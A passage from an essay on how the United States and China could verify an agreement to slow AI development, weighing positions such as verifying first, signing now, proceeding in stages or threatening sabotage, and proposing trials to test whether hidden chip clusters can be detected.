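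AI companies will build some of what inspectors need for their own reasons, such as protecting their models from theft. They have much less reason to build a data centre that both governments trust, which is one of the projects that Scher and Thiergart say must start early. Only governments can arrange such a data centre, and they are unlikely to do so unless they expect to use it.

Political support could also arrive suddenly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sets its scenario after a warning shot, an AI accident frightening enough to change minds, and cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. If such an accident made both governments want a limit within weeks, they would have to use whatever verification tools already existed, so even someone who doubts that a treaty is possible today has good reason to build them early.

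### Facts that would favour each position

| Position | Facts that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Verify first | A short secret lead would be permanent, good tools are one or two years away, and a race until then carries little danger |
| Sign now | The honest state could recover from being deceived, continued racing is very dangerous, and intelligence agencies can already find any cluster large enough to matter |
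| Proceed in stages | Early steps are useful on their own, and governments can improve their tools faster than violators can shrink their projects |
| Threaten sabotage | Dangerous projects are easy to find and damage, both sides recognise the same red line, and an attack would not lead to war |

Governments could investigate some of these facts without negotiating. The United States could place 10,000 chips in an ordinary building on its own territory, run a large training job there and ask a separate team to find the site using only the kinds of evidence it could collect in China. If the team succeeded within weeks in repeated trials, the case for signing before better tools arrive would be much stronger. If it failed, a low cap would need better tools or wider rights of inspection, and a threat of sabotage would be limited by the same difficulty in finding hidden sites. China could run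 the same trial. These trials could not show how long a lead would last or how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and the choice between waiting and signing depends heavily on both.
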